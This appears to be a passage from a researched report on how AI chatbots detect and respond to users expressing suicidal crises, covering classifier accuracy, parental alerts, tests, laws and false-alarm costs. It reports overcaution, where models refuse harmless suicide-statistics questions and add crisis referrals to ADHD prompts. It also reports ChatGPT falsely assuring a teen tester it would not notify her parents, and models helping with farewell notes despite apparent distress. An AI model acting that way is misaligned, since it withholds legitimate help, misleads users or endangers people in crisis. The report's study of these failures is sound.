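These disagreements limit how much accuracy anyone can demonstrate. At a base rate of 0.05%, a detector would need 99.95% specificity, and to check that, researchers need labels with even fewer errors. In the Ash audit, two psychologists agreed on 332 (97%) of the 343 conversations they both rated. That is excellent by clinical standards, and they would surely agree even more often about everyday topics such as recipes and homework. But a detector's false alarms come mostly from ambiguous messages, which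 another clinician might have called a crisis. Better models won't remove this uncertainty, because clinicians disagree about the right answer.

### Messages that resemble a crisis

A person in despair and a songwriter can type the same line. Users also ask general chatbots to write crime fiction, joke about dying of embarrassment, paste in lyrics and ask what to do about a friend who seems suicidal. A detector has to leave most of these other messages unflagged, and the available tests provide little evidence of whether it can.

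The dialogues that Byun and colleagues built take place in seven settings, including a therapy session, a visit to a doctor and an online comment thread, but none is a conversation with a chatbot. *Copewell* did include exaggeration and worry about another person, but its test was very small. The Ash and peer support data are real, but people go to those services to talk about their problems, so they are unlikely to ask for help with a murder mystery. The choice of test messages can matter a lot. The specificity of Nelson and colleagues' filter, for example, fell sharply on harmless messages about suicide and self-harm.

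Specificity could be higher or lower on a general chatbot than in the table, because users also send it unrelated messages, fiction and jokes. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes research on real-time detection in consumer chatbots as virtually nonexistent, so outsiders don't know which it is, although the companies have the conversations needed to find out.

It isn't always clear what should count as a false alarm. If a user is worried about a friend, a flag is wrong about the user, but a helpline number could still be useful to both of them. A detector that ignored every request presented as a story or as research would raise fewer false alarms, but it would also miss people who use these framings to disguise a real crisis, such as Django Ellenhorn, who hid one behind a student's questions.

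### From an expressed crisis to a death

Even a classifier that recognized every expressed crisis would miss some people who attempt suicide, because they have told no one beforehand. It would also flag many people who will not die by suicide, since most people who express suicidal thoughts do not.

Teismann and colleagues report that about 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behavior don't tell others about them. They also cite surveys in which 11% to 17% of people who had attempted suicide said they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand. A detector that reads words can't recognize the risk in such cases unless the person's other remarks hint at it.

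Even a direct question can miss many people who later attempt suicide. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* examined a version of the PHQ-9 for teenagers and found that 67.9% of the adolescents who attempted suicide within a year had reported no thoughts of death or self-harm on its suicide question. Some may have concealed these thoughts, and others may have developed them later.

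People might disclose more to a chatbot than to a questionnaire. A chatbot is available when a thought occurs, and Glasner and colleagues point to research suggesting that people disclose more readily to software because they fear judgment less. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she had not told her therapist. But the studies described here don't measure what share of people who attempt suicide mentioned it to a chatbot beforehand, and without that figure, nobody can say how many deaths an ideal detector would have a chance of preventing.

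Teismann and colleagues describe a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years after they completed the PHQ-9. About one in 3,000 of those who had reported no suicidal thoughts died by suicide, compared with about ten in 3,000 of those who had reported such thoughts nearly every day. The risk was ten times higher in the second group, but 99.7% of that group did not die by suicide during the study.

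Attempts are more common than deaths, so the same answer has a higher PPV for attempts. In the study of teenagers, reporting such thoughts nearly every day had a PPV of 4.8% for a suicide attempt, meaning that about one in 20 of those who gave this answer went on to make an attempt. The PPV was this low even though the answer was very specific, with only about 0.4% of the adolescents who made no attempt having given it.

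An expressed crisis can also be a poor guide to present danger. In the Sona study, clinicians tried to contact participants after an alert from either a PHQ-9 answer or the classifier that read their conversations. They completed 71 assessments using a short set of standard questions. In 30, the person answered no to every question about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. In 40, the person reported recent thoughts or a past attempt but was not having suicidal thoughts at that moment. In the remaining one, which followed a questionnaire alert, the person was having suicidal thoughts at the time. Clinicians found no current suicidal thoughts in the 21 assessments that followed a conversation alert.

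The conversation alerts may have been correct despite these results. Someone can express a real crisis in the evening and feel differently by the time a clinician calls, or deny it to a stranger. The clinicians also reached fewer than half of the people who triggered alerts, and those they didn't reach may have been in more danger. But the results show why a classifier with near-perfect scores on labeled dialogues can still produce alerts that rarely lead clinicians to someone in immediate danger.

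Suppose that a chatbot has a billion weekly users and that their suicide rate matches the world average. Glasner and colleagues put the number of suicides worldwide at more than 720,000 a year, or about 1,700 a week for every billion people. If 0.15% of the users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, that is 1.5 million people. Even if everyone who died by suicide that week had shown these signs, only about one in 880 of the users who showed them would have died.

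Some of the others would die after that week. The figure for a year would be highest if the same 1.5 million people showed explicit signs every week and included every user who died. About 88,000 of them, or 6%, would then die over the year. The real share must be much lower, because different people go through crises at different times and many of those who die have never told anyone. A real chatbot's users also differ from the world's population in age, country and health, so this illustration isn't an estimate of how many of them die by suicide.

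## What do chatbots do now when they detect a crisis, and how well does it work?

Most people who express a crisis to a chatbot will not die by suicide, so companies need responses that do some good even when the danger turns out to be small. The mildest response is to show a helpline number. At the other extreme, OpenAI now contacts a parent or friend of some users, but only after a trained reviewer has looked at the case.

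### Banners, replies and rerouting

Anthropic runs a classifier on live conversations at Claude.ai, its website for the chatbot Claude. When the classifier flags a possible crisis, a banner offers the user a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call and other resources for their country. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of verified helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the listings.

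Anthropic's classifier is meant to flag fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm as well as possible suicidal ideation. A banner shown to a novelist is therefore not a false alarm, as it would be if the classifier were meant to flag only users in crisis. The wider target makes sense for a banner, because the novelist can ignore it and someone who presents a real crisis as a story still sees a number to call.

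Anthropic also trains Claude itself to respond to crises with compassion and point people to human help, and gives it written instructions to do so. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk. In longer conversations, it did so in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on related subjects, such as suicide prevention research.

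ChatGPT likewise combines trained replies with local helplines. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had begun rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Rerouting a user by mistake does little harm, since they still get an answer, though from a model they didn't choose.

Google has said less about how its chatbot Gemini detects a crisis. It told Axios (*Study*, 2026) only that it applies the same research-backed approach to its AI tools that it has long used to help people find crisis support. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Gemini, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Claude. It found that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but that all four consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions in young people.

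### Alerts to a parent or a friend

In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced alerts for parents. A parent and a teenager must first link their accounts, with the teenager's consent. If OpenAI's systems detect signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small, specially trained team reviews the case. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

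OpenAI acknowledged that "we might sometimes raise an alarm when there isn't real danger", but considered this better than staying silent. It was also working out when to contact emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extended the idea to adults, who can choose whether to use it:

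1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to reach out first and suggests how to begin.
3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case. OpenAI tries to do this in under an hour.
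4. If the reviewers also find that the concern may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message by email, text or in the app.
5. The message gives the general reason, that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, and asks the contact to check in. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.

This design limits the damage from a classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly detects a crisis, the user sees an unnecessary warning, but the system alerts the friend only if a reviewer makes the same mistake. The friend also learns little about what the user wrote. But the system can't help anyone who hasn't signed up. Sophie Rottenberg, who asked ChatGPT to keep everything private, would have had to name a contact beforehand.

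Human review also limits how often the classifier can fire. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Suppose that 1% of them, or ten million people, have named a contact or linked a parent, and that 0.15% of these show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A detector as accurate as the language model that judged conversations in the Ash audit would flag all 15,000 and about 80,000 others. At five minutes per case, reviewing them would take about 200 people working full time. A small team could keep up only if far fewer people had enrolled or if the classifier required much stronger evidence and therefore missed more crises.

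OpenAI needs a much higher threshold for sending an alert than for showing a banner. Only the user sees a mistaken banner, while a mistaken alert can frighten a family or expose something a teenager wanted to keep private.

### Testing the alerts

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI also promised to alert parents about eating disorders, and it launched those alerts on September 10.

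Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts before and after the August launch, using more than 4,000 prompts. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 (*ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a supposed 13-year-old's account that was linked to a parent. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 251 warranted a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. Each came within an hour of the testing on that topic, but neither included the time of the conversation. No more alerts came as the conversations on those topics continued. Before the launch, testers had sent 990 prompts, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource, from another account. That account also produced two alerts, three hours and three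 days after the first serious disclosure.

Dividing the two alerts by the 251 prompts gives a misleadingly low sensitivity of under 1%. The psychiatrists judged whether a teenager should be offered help, such as a helpline or a referral to a professional, which is a much lower bar than contacting a parent. All the prompts also came from one account, and a system could reasonably send one alert about a continuing crisis instead of a hundred. The system did alert the parent to both topics, suicide and disordered eating. A more serious concern is that it sent no reminders, so a parent who missed the first message would have heard nothing more.

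A second experiment produced worse results. The testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent. They played four teenagers in crisis, two of them with eating disorders, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. In every conversation, they explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert.

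OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking (Fried, *Not safe for kids*, 2026). It told Tech Times UK that linking can take several hours because it checks that the adult is the parent (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). This delay happens only once, and OpenAI says it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked. The Youth AI Safety Institute stood by its conclusions, answering that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours, roughly the time OpenAI had told it to allow.

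The institute does not say how many accounts had finished linking, and the absence of alerts is hard to interpret without that number. If there were 13 accounts and all had finished linking, the absence of alerts would be strong evidence that the system notifies parents in fewer than about one in five such cases. If only four had, the true figure could be as high as one in two. Some of the eating disorder conversations may also have taken place before September 10, when OpenAI launched those alerts.

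The institute concludes that alerts depend more on weeks of accumulated history than on how serious a disclosure is. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. The accounts that produced alerts had been linked for longer, but they were also paid, while the new accounts were free. Because people review each case, outsiders also can't tell whether the classifier missed the conversations or the reviewers decided against an alert.

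In another test, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, even though the account was linked and alerts were on. A teenager might reveal more because of that assurance and then feel betrayed when an alert went out.

Parents may get no alerts if their teenager gives a false age. The institute registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and, over seven days, sent about 1,000 prompts containing signs that the user was much younger. In some prompts, testers said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched an account to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that its system needs several signals and can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age, and that it adds some protections in the meantime.

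### Testing the referrals

The institute also examined whether ChatGPT's replies directed teenagers to sources of help. It ran the same 390 mental health prompts before and after the launch. The psychiatrists had judged that 201 of these prompts warranted a crisis resource.

| What the reply to these 201 prompts included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis helpline | 33% | 23% |
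| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any helpline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals across many conditions, including depression, psychosis and eating disorders. It did better on suicide and self-harm, offering some resource in 88% of replies both before and after the launch, but the share of replies that named a helpline fell from 88% to 77%.

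The fall from 77% to 74% is only about six prompts. The decline in helplines is larger, about 20 prompts, but OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the launch may not have caused it. The institute also did not measure how consistently its testers scored the replies. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute receives funding from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it evaluates.

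OpenAI told Fried that its own larger-scale data showed helplines being displayed to users under 18 more often over the same period. The two findings could both be true, because OpenAI measured real use, where the number of displays depends on what teenagers write and how many of them write it, while the institute scored replies to a fixed set of prompts.

ChatGPT also asked fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often about whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterward, only 13% did, so ChatGPT had fewer chances to learn what a teenager hadn't volunteered.

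### Why prompt tests reveal misses but not false alarms

Because the institute wrote its prompts to look like crises, its tests can measure how often ChatGPT fails to respond to a crisis, but not how often OpenAI alarms a parent for no reason. A system that sent an alert for every message a teenager typed would have passed the institute's alert test perfectly.

Counting false alarms requires a great many ordinary conversations. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts and each week OpenAI wrongly alerts the parents of one in 1,000. That would be about 1,000 false alarms a week, or 52,000 a year. Yet testers who used 20 accounts to chat about homework for a week would have a 98% chance of seeing none.

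The lack of alerts in the institute's tests might therefore mean the system is faulty or that OpenAI has set a high threshold to protect families from false alarms. Only OpenAI has the data to tell which. The right response can also be unclear. One of the teenagers the testers played had an abusive father and said she would be in danger if anyone contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but an alert could have caused harm.

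The tests include one measure of excessive caution. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) warranted a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's replies included one. The institute worries that a teenager who keeps seeing unnecessary referrals may stop reading them before one matters.

### Do chatbots refer people once they recognize a crisis?

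Chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help, according to new research covered in the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 9, 2026). The research is probably the AI data company Scale AI's *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which appeared the same month and has the same main finding.

Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they listed criteria for a good reply, 6,901 in all. Twenty-five leading models then replied to the conversations, and three language models judged the replies. The judges agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

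The median model met 71% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88%. Models were very good at avoiding moralizing and harmful content. They were worse at calming the situation (median 46%) and directing users to suitable help (median 70%).

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted it to take to connect the user with help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete replies and the conversations around them, and found that 94.5% of the conversations still offered some route to a human being and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. By these figures, about 2% of recognized crises ended without the user being offered any route to help. In about 6%, the final reply offered none.

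In the study TIME reported, the chatbots usually referred people somewhere, but their advice was often generic or incomplete. If the claim that chatbots frequently fail to refer people is based on that study, it is too strong.

When researchers showed a model the missed criterion along with two replies, it nearly always picked the reply that met the criterion. Without seeing the criterion, it usually picked the reply that lacked the step. For steps that connect people with help, the models' output explicitly defended the omission in 39% of cases. The study doesn't settle whether these omissions were mistakes, which clinicians would have to judge. But the result suggests that developers could change much of this behavior without building a more capable model.

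The test also showed that one model's filter was poorly targeted. The model returned no reply in 7.5% of all conversations, but the rate was 34% when the user was becoming agitated and only 0.8% when the conversation was about planning suicide.

Rein and colleagues tested the models without the apps built around them, so their results don't include banners or alerts. A banner could supply a phone number that the reply left out, just as each of the two safeguards in Ash made up for the other's failures. The conversations were also simulated and mostly short, with no more than five messages from the user.

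Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 longer exchanges with dozens of models and found that the leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, Axios reports. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. They often recommended support and supplied the material in the same reply, which someone counting referrals would count as a success.

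### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, was the first of several state laws on the subject. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm that users express, and to refer those users to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Violations can cost up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

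California's SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to publish details of that protocol. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal ideation. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referral notices they issued. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but sets no accuracy standard for them.

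Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in March 2026. Oregon's law also requires further intervention for users who continue to express suicidal thoughts after a referral, but doesn't define that intervention (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Washington's law covers signs of eating disorders as well.

In September 2026, California went further with SB 1119, a law named after Adam Raine. It requires a chatbot's operator to alert the user's parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and companies that fail to act could be held liable (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). OpenAI supported the law.

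| Law | In force | Detection | Response | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Reasonable efforts | Referral | None |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Implied by the duty to refer | Referral | Yearly count of referrals to the state, from July 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Reasonable methods | Referral | Published yearly count of referrals |
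| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Evidence-based methods | Referral, then further intervention | Published yearly count of referrals |
| California SB 1119 (June 2026 draft) | July 2027 for most duties | Implied by the duty to refer | Referral and alert to linked parents | Confidential yearly audits |

The last row comes from *Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in June. The details may have changed before the governor signed the bill. The June version gave operators 12 hours to notify a linked parent once a child's account showed a "substantial risk" of serious harm. It didn't define "substantial" as a probability, so companies would have to choose the action threshold themselves. It set penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The analysis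 mentions no duty to limit false alerts, so a cautious company would have a reason to alert too many parents.

The first four laws don't require companies to report how many crises their detectors miss or how many of their alarms are false. The June version of SB 1119 didn't list these figures either, although its auditors could ask for them.

The referral counts will be easy to misread. In the earlier example of a million messages, the Verily filter would issue about 21 times as many referals as a perfect detector, and nearly all of them would be false alarms. Someone who looked only at the count would think the filter had found far more people in crisis. A company that shows banners on fiction, as Anthropic does, will report a higher number than one that doesn't, even if their users are equally distressed. Year-to-year changes within one company may be more informative, if it hasn't changed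 its classifier or threshold.

### What companies have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have published a lot about how their systems are supposed to work, but much less about how often those systems are wrong.

| Company | Published | Missing from these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Estimates of how many users and messages show signs of crisis; the steps before an alert; the one-hour goal for review | How many alerts it sends; how many flags reviewers reject; how many crises it misses; what exactly triggers a review |
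| Anthropic | How often Claude replies appropriately; how often it refuses harmless requests; what kinds of conversation trigger the banner | How often the banner appears; the classifier's sensitivity and specificity |

The Youth AI Safety Institute credits OpenAI with publishing more about its August launch than many companies do, but notes that it did not release the safety data on individual features that parents or researchers would need to check its claims. Some smaller services have been more open about errors. The studies of Ash and Sona, for example, reported both missed crises and false alarms.

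OpenAI could easily publish the share of flags that its reviewers uphold. Because they examine every case before an alert goes out, this share estimates the classifier's PPV. The estimate would depend on the reviewers' judgment, and it would measure how often flagged conversations show signs of serious concern, not how often they precede attempts or deaths. Parents and researchers would still learn far more from it than from a count of referrals.

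Estimating how many crises the classifier misses is harder, because real cases are so rare among the conversations it doesn't flag. Reviewers could find more of these cases by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold. They would also need a random sample to catch crises that the classifier scored very low, like the image that scored 0% according to the Raines' complaint.

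## What do false alarms cost, and who pays?

The harm from a false alarm depends on the step it triggers. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it wastes a few seconds, but an unnecessary police visit can end with the person in a psychiatric hospital. Companies set the thresholds and pay the reviewers, while users, their families and public services bear most of the other burdens.

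### Harmless questions, scripted answers

The mildest steps affect the most people. In late 2024, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated each question by the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. The researchers then asked each chatbot every question 100 times.

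Petrova (2025) reports in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all refused every very-high-risk question. ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk question, such as a request for suicide statistics, but Gemini answered only a quarter of them directly. ChatGPT was also overcautious, often declining low-risk requests for help, such as one for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. When it referred users to a hotline, it gave an outdated number instead of 988.

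Those models are now old. *Beyond Simulations*, the audit of the mental health chatbot Ash, put the same 30 questions to Ash and several newer models. The table combines some of its results with RAND's.

| Model | Direct answers to very-low-risk questions | Direct answers to high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (RAND) | 100% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RAND) | 100% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (RAND) | 25% | 20% |
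| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 | 63% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36% | 0% |
| Ash | 5% | 0% |

An ideal model would score 100% in the first column and close to zero in the second. None of these does. The models that answered few or no high-risk questions also turned away many people with harmless ones. But the trade-off isn't fixed, because Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro in both columns. (The comparison is rough, since people coded RAND's replies and a language model coded the later ones.)

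If a user asks how many Americans die by suicide each year, a cautious model might ask what prompted the question instead of answering. That could be a good reply on a mental health app, where people come to talk about themselves, but it would be useless to a student writing an essay. The Ash researchers acknowledge that their model's low figure could reflect either sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance.

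A false alarm doesn't have to interrupt the conversation. In the Ash app, the classifier can display a banner while the chatbot replies as usual, so a user flagged by mistake still gets an answer.

### When the chatbot pulls back

A scripted reply can do more damage when the user really is in distress. Clinicians generally want such a conversation to continue, because asking people about suicidal thoughts does not create them and may reduce them. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested whether a language model would continue the conversation. They asked 43 therapists and trainees to play clients who disclosed, one after another, seven risk factors such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The participants then rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model roughly comparable to GPT-4o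 mini.

Nearly all of the model's replies expressed empathy and urged the client to seek support, but only 14% invited the client to keep talking. Invitations became rarer as the client disclosed more. When the client disclosed past self-harm, an invitation was about one-sixth as likely at the seventh message as at the first.

Newer chatbots seldom withdraw like this. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined each referral, up to ten times. Every chatbot suggested outside help at first. After a refusal, 14 of the 17 offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies.

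The chatbots differed much more in how long they repeated the referral. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. All the simulated users were in crisis, so the study did not measure false alarms. But a persistent chatbot that wrongly judged a user to be in crisis could keep repeating the referral unless the user's explanation led it to stop.

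### How people react to a referral

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterward, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot kept giving the same advice, went to sleep. But 60% took another constructive step, such as using a coping technique the chatbot had suggested (22%), seeking professional care (20%) or talking to someone they knew (18%).

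These responses don't show that helpline messages are ineffective. Most respondents were satisfied with the chatbot, and more than half had never tried a helpline, so they may have been less likely than most people to call one. Only four described active suicidal ideation. The sample was also small. Even if all 53 respondents had received a referral and the true rate of calling were 5%, there would be about a 7% chance of finding no callers.

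In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how people experience a chatbot's refusal to engage with something they brought up. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One man had been chatting about how alcohol affected him as he got older when the chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He no longer felt it was on his side and began to worry about what would happen to his information. Another user felt ashamed, as though she had done something wrong.

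The survey suggests that such reactions are far from universal. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, users rated refusals 3.6 on average and professionals rated them 4.1. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.1) higher than the short-term ones (3.5). The ratings may be too negative, because Tang and colleagues took their examples from news stories and Reddit posts, where people mostly describe bad experiences.

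*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can leave someone in severe distress feeling rejected and alone, which may increase the physical danger the refusal was meant to reduce. This is plausible, but the argument is conceptual and does not establish how often it happens.

### The reviewers' workload

Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users and 0.15% of them express a crisis. A classifier judges each user once a week, with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It flags 1.35 million users in crisis and almost a million others, or about 2.35 million in total. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case and works 40 hours without a break gets through 480 cases a week, so the company needs about 4,900 reviewers.

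The next table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Users flagged per week | Share in crisis | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.35 million | 57% | 4,900 |
| Specificity of 99% | 11.3 million | 12% | 23,600 |
| Specificity of 99.99% | 1.45 million | 93% | 3,000 |
| Specificity of 99.99%, sensitivity of 50% | 0.85 million | 88% | 1,800 |
| 15 minutes per case | 2.35 million | 57% | 14,700 |
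| Classifier checks each of 20 messages per user | 21.1 million | 6% | 44,000 |

The last row assumes independent errors and the same 90% sensitivity per user, so it probably overstates the number of false alarms. Every row understates the staff needed to cover nights, weekends and many languages, or to review each case within an hour, as OpenAI aims to do for its Trusted Contact alerts.

Even a classifier that raised no false alarms would flag 1.35 million users in crisis, enough work for 2,800 reviewers. A company with a small team therefore has to leave many real crises unreviewed.

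Human review reduces users' privacy. In the first row, strangers would each week read the conversations of about a million people who had expressed no crisis. Some would have been writing songs, and others asking for help with a friend.

False alarms may also make reviewers worse at their job. Hospital staff who hear mostly false alarms from patient monitors can become slower to respond, a problem called alarm fatigue. At 99% specificity, a reviewer would open about seven false alarms for every real crisis and might start to expect the next case to be another false alarm. A stricter threshold, like the one the Ash researchers adopted, reduces reviewers' workload but leaves weaker signs unread. Accurate flags are a burden too, since each reviewer in the first row would read about 275 real disclosures a week.

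### Alerts that reach the wrong person

A mistaken alert frightens a family and forces the user to explain a private conversation. An alert can also do harm when the classifier is right, because the recipient may be part of the problem. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 40% of respondents had turned to a chatbot because of a distressing situation involving someone in their life. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend, and the crisis was about him. Another was struggling with being LGBTQ+ in an area they described as homophobic, and had not come out to family or friends. OpenAI's alerts include no transcript, but a worried parent will still ask what is wrong.

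In October 2014 Samaritans, the British helpline charity, launched Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed and emailed the subscriber if it found phrases that suggested distress. The people whose tweets it scanned had not agreed to this, and critics warned that bullies could use the alerts to learn when someone was vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app within two weeks and later closed it permanently.

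OpenAI's Trusted Contact avoids the worst of this because users choose whether to take part and who receives the alert. OpenAI's alerts for teenagers go to a parent, so a teenager with a dangerous parent has less protection.

### What happened in schools

American schools offer the closest comparison to chatbot alerts. Thousands of districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. The figures below therefore cover more than suicide.

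Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 triggered by homework, according to an Associated Press analysis described in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). The principal's office summoned students from a photography class because Gaggle had wrongly detected nudity in their pictures. Another student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts.

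The officials counted more than a third of Gaggle's alerts as worth attention. An equally accurate general chatbot would struggle to match that share, because Gaggle looks for several kinds of trouble that together are more common than suicidal crises. Even so, a group of students sued the district in federal court, accusing it of "drag-net searches" of students who were not suspected of anything, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*.

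In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students within a year, about 10% of the district. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times*, describes a student there who had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Students at an arts school probably write more fiction and poetry than others, which may explain much of the difference.

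The rules for responding to an alert can matter more than the software's accuracy. In 2023, Gaggle flagged an offensive joke about killing people that a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee had made to her friends. Police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a teachable moment.

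That case was about violence, not suicide, but the same problem arises with both when the law prescribes the response, because people who see that an alarm is false have little freedom to ignore it. California's SB 1119 also requires a response to detected threats of self-harm, though that response, a message to a parent, is much less drastic than an arrest.

### Police and hospitals

Facebook went further than chatbot companies have. From 2017, it used software to look for suicidal posts and live videos, and its reviewers could ask the emergency services to check on a user. In late 2018, the company reported that it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. That figure doesn't show how many of them were in danger or how the visits ended.

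A chatbot's referral to a helpline can also lead to a police visit, and helpline staff may trace the person's location to arrange it. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people, including some who had experienced suicidal crises, that emergency intervention can be especially fraught for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence.

Involuntary hospitalization is the most drastic outcome counted in the school record. Lurye reports that the school safety program in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act allows involuntary hospitalization when authorities believe that someone poses a risk to themselves or others. The district has more than 100,000 students, so it received far fewer alerts per student than Lawrence did, and its alerts may have been more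 serious.

Some of the 72 cases may have involved students in grave danger, though the total doesn't show how many. But the harm was serious for any who were not. Sam Boyd, an attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that a very large number of children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic and damaging rather than helpful. Hospitalization has no proven effect on suicide risk, as Lundahl notes, so someone who was never in much danger has little to gain from being admitted and a good deal to lose.

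Letting software decide who is hospitalized could make unnecessary admissions more common. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, recommended hospitalization for every veteran whose case it assessed, however acute the risk, which made its advice useless for deciding who needed to be admitted.

### Who gets more of the false alarms

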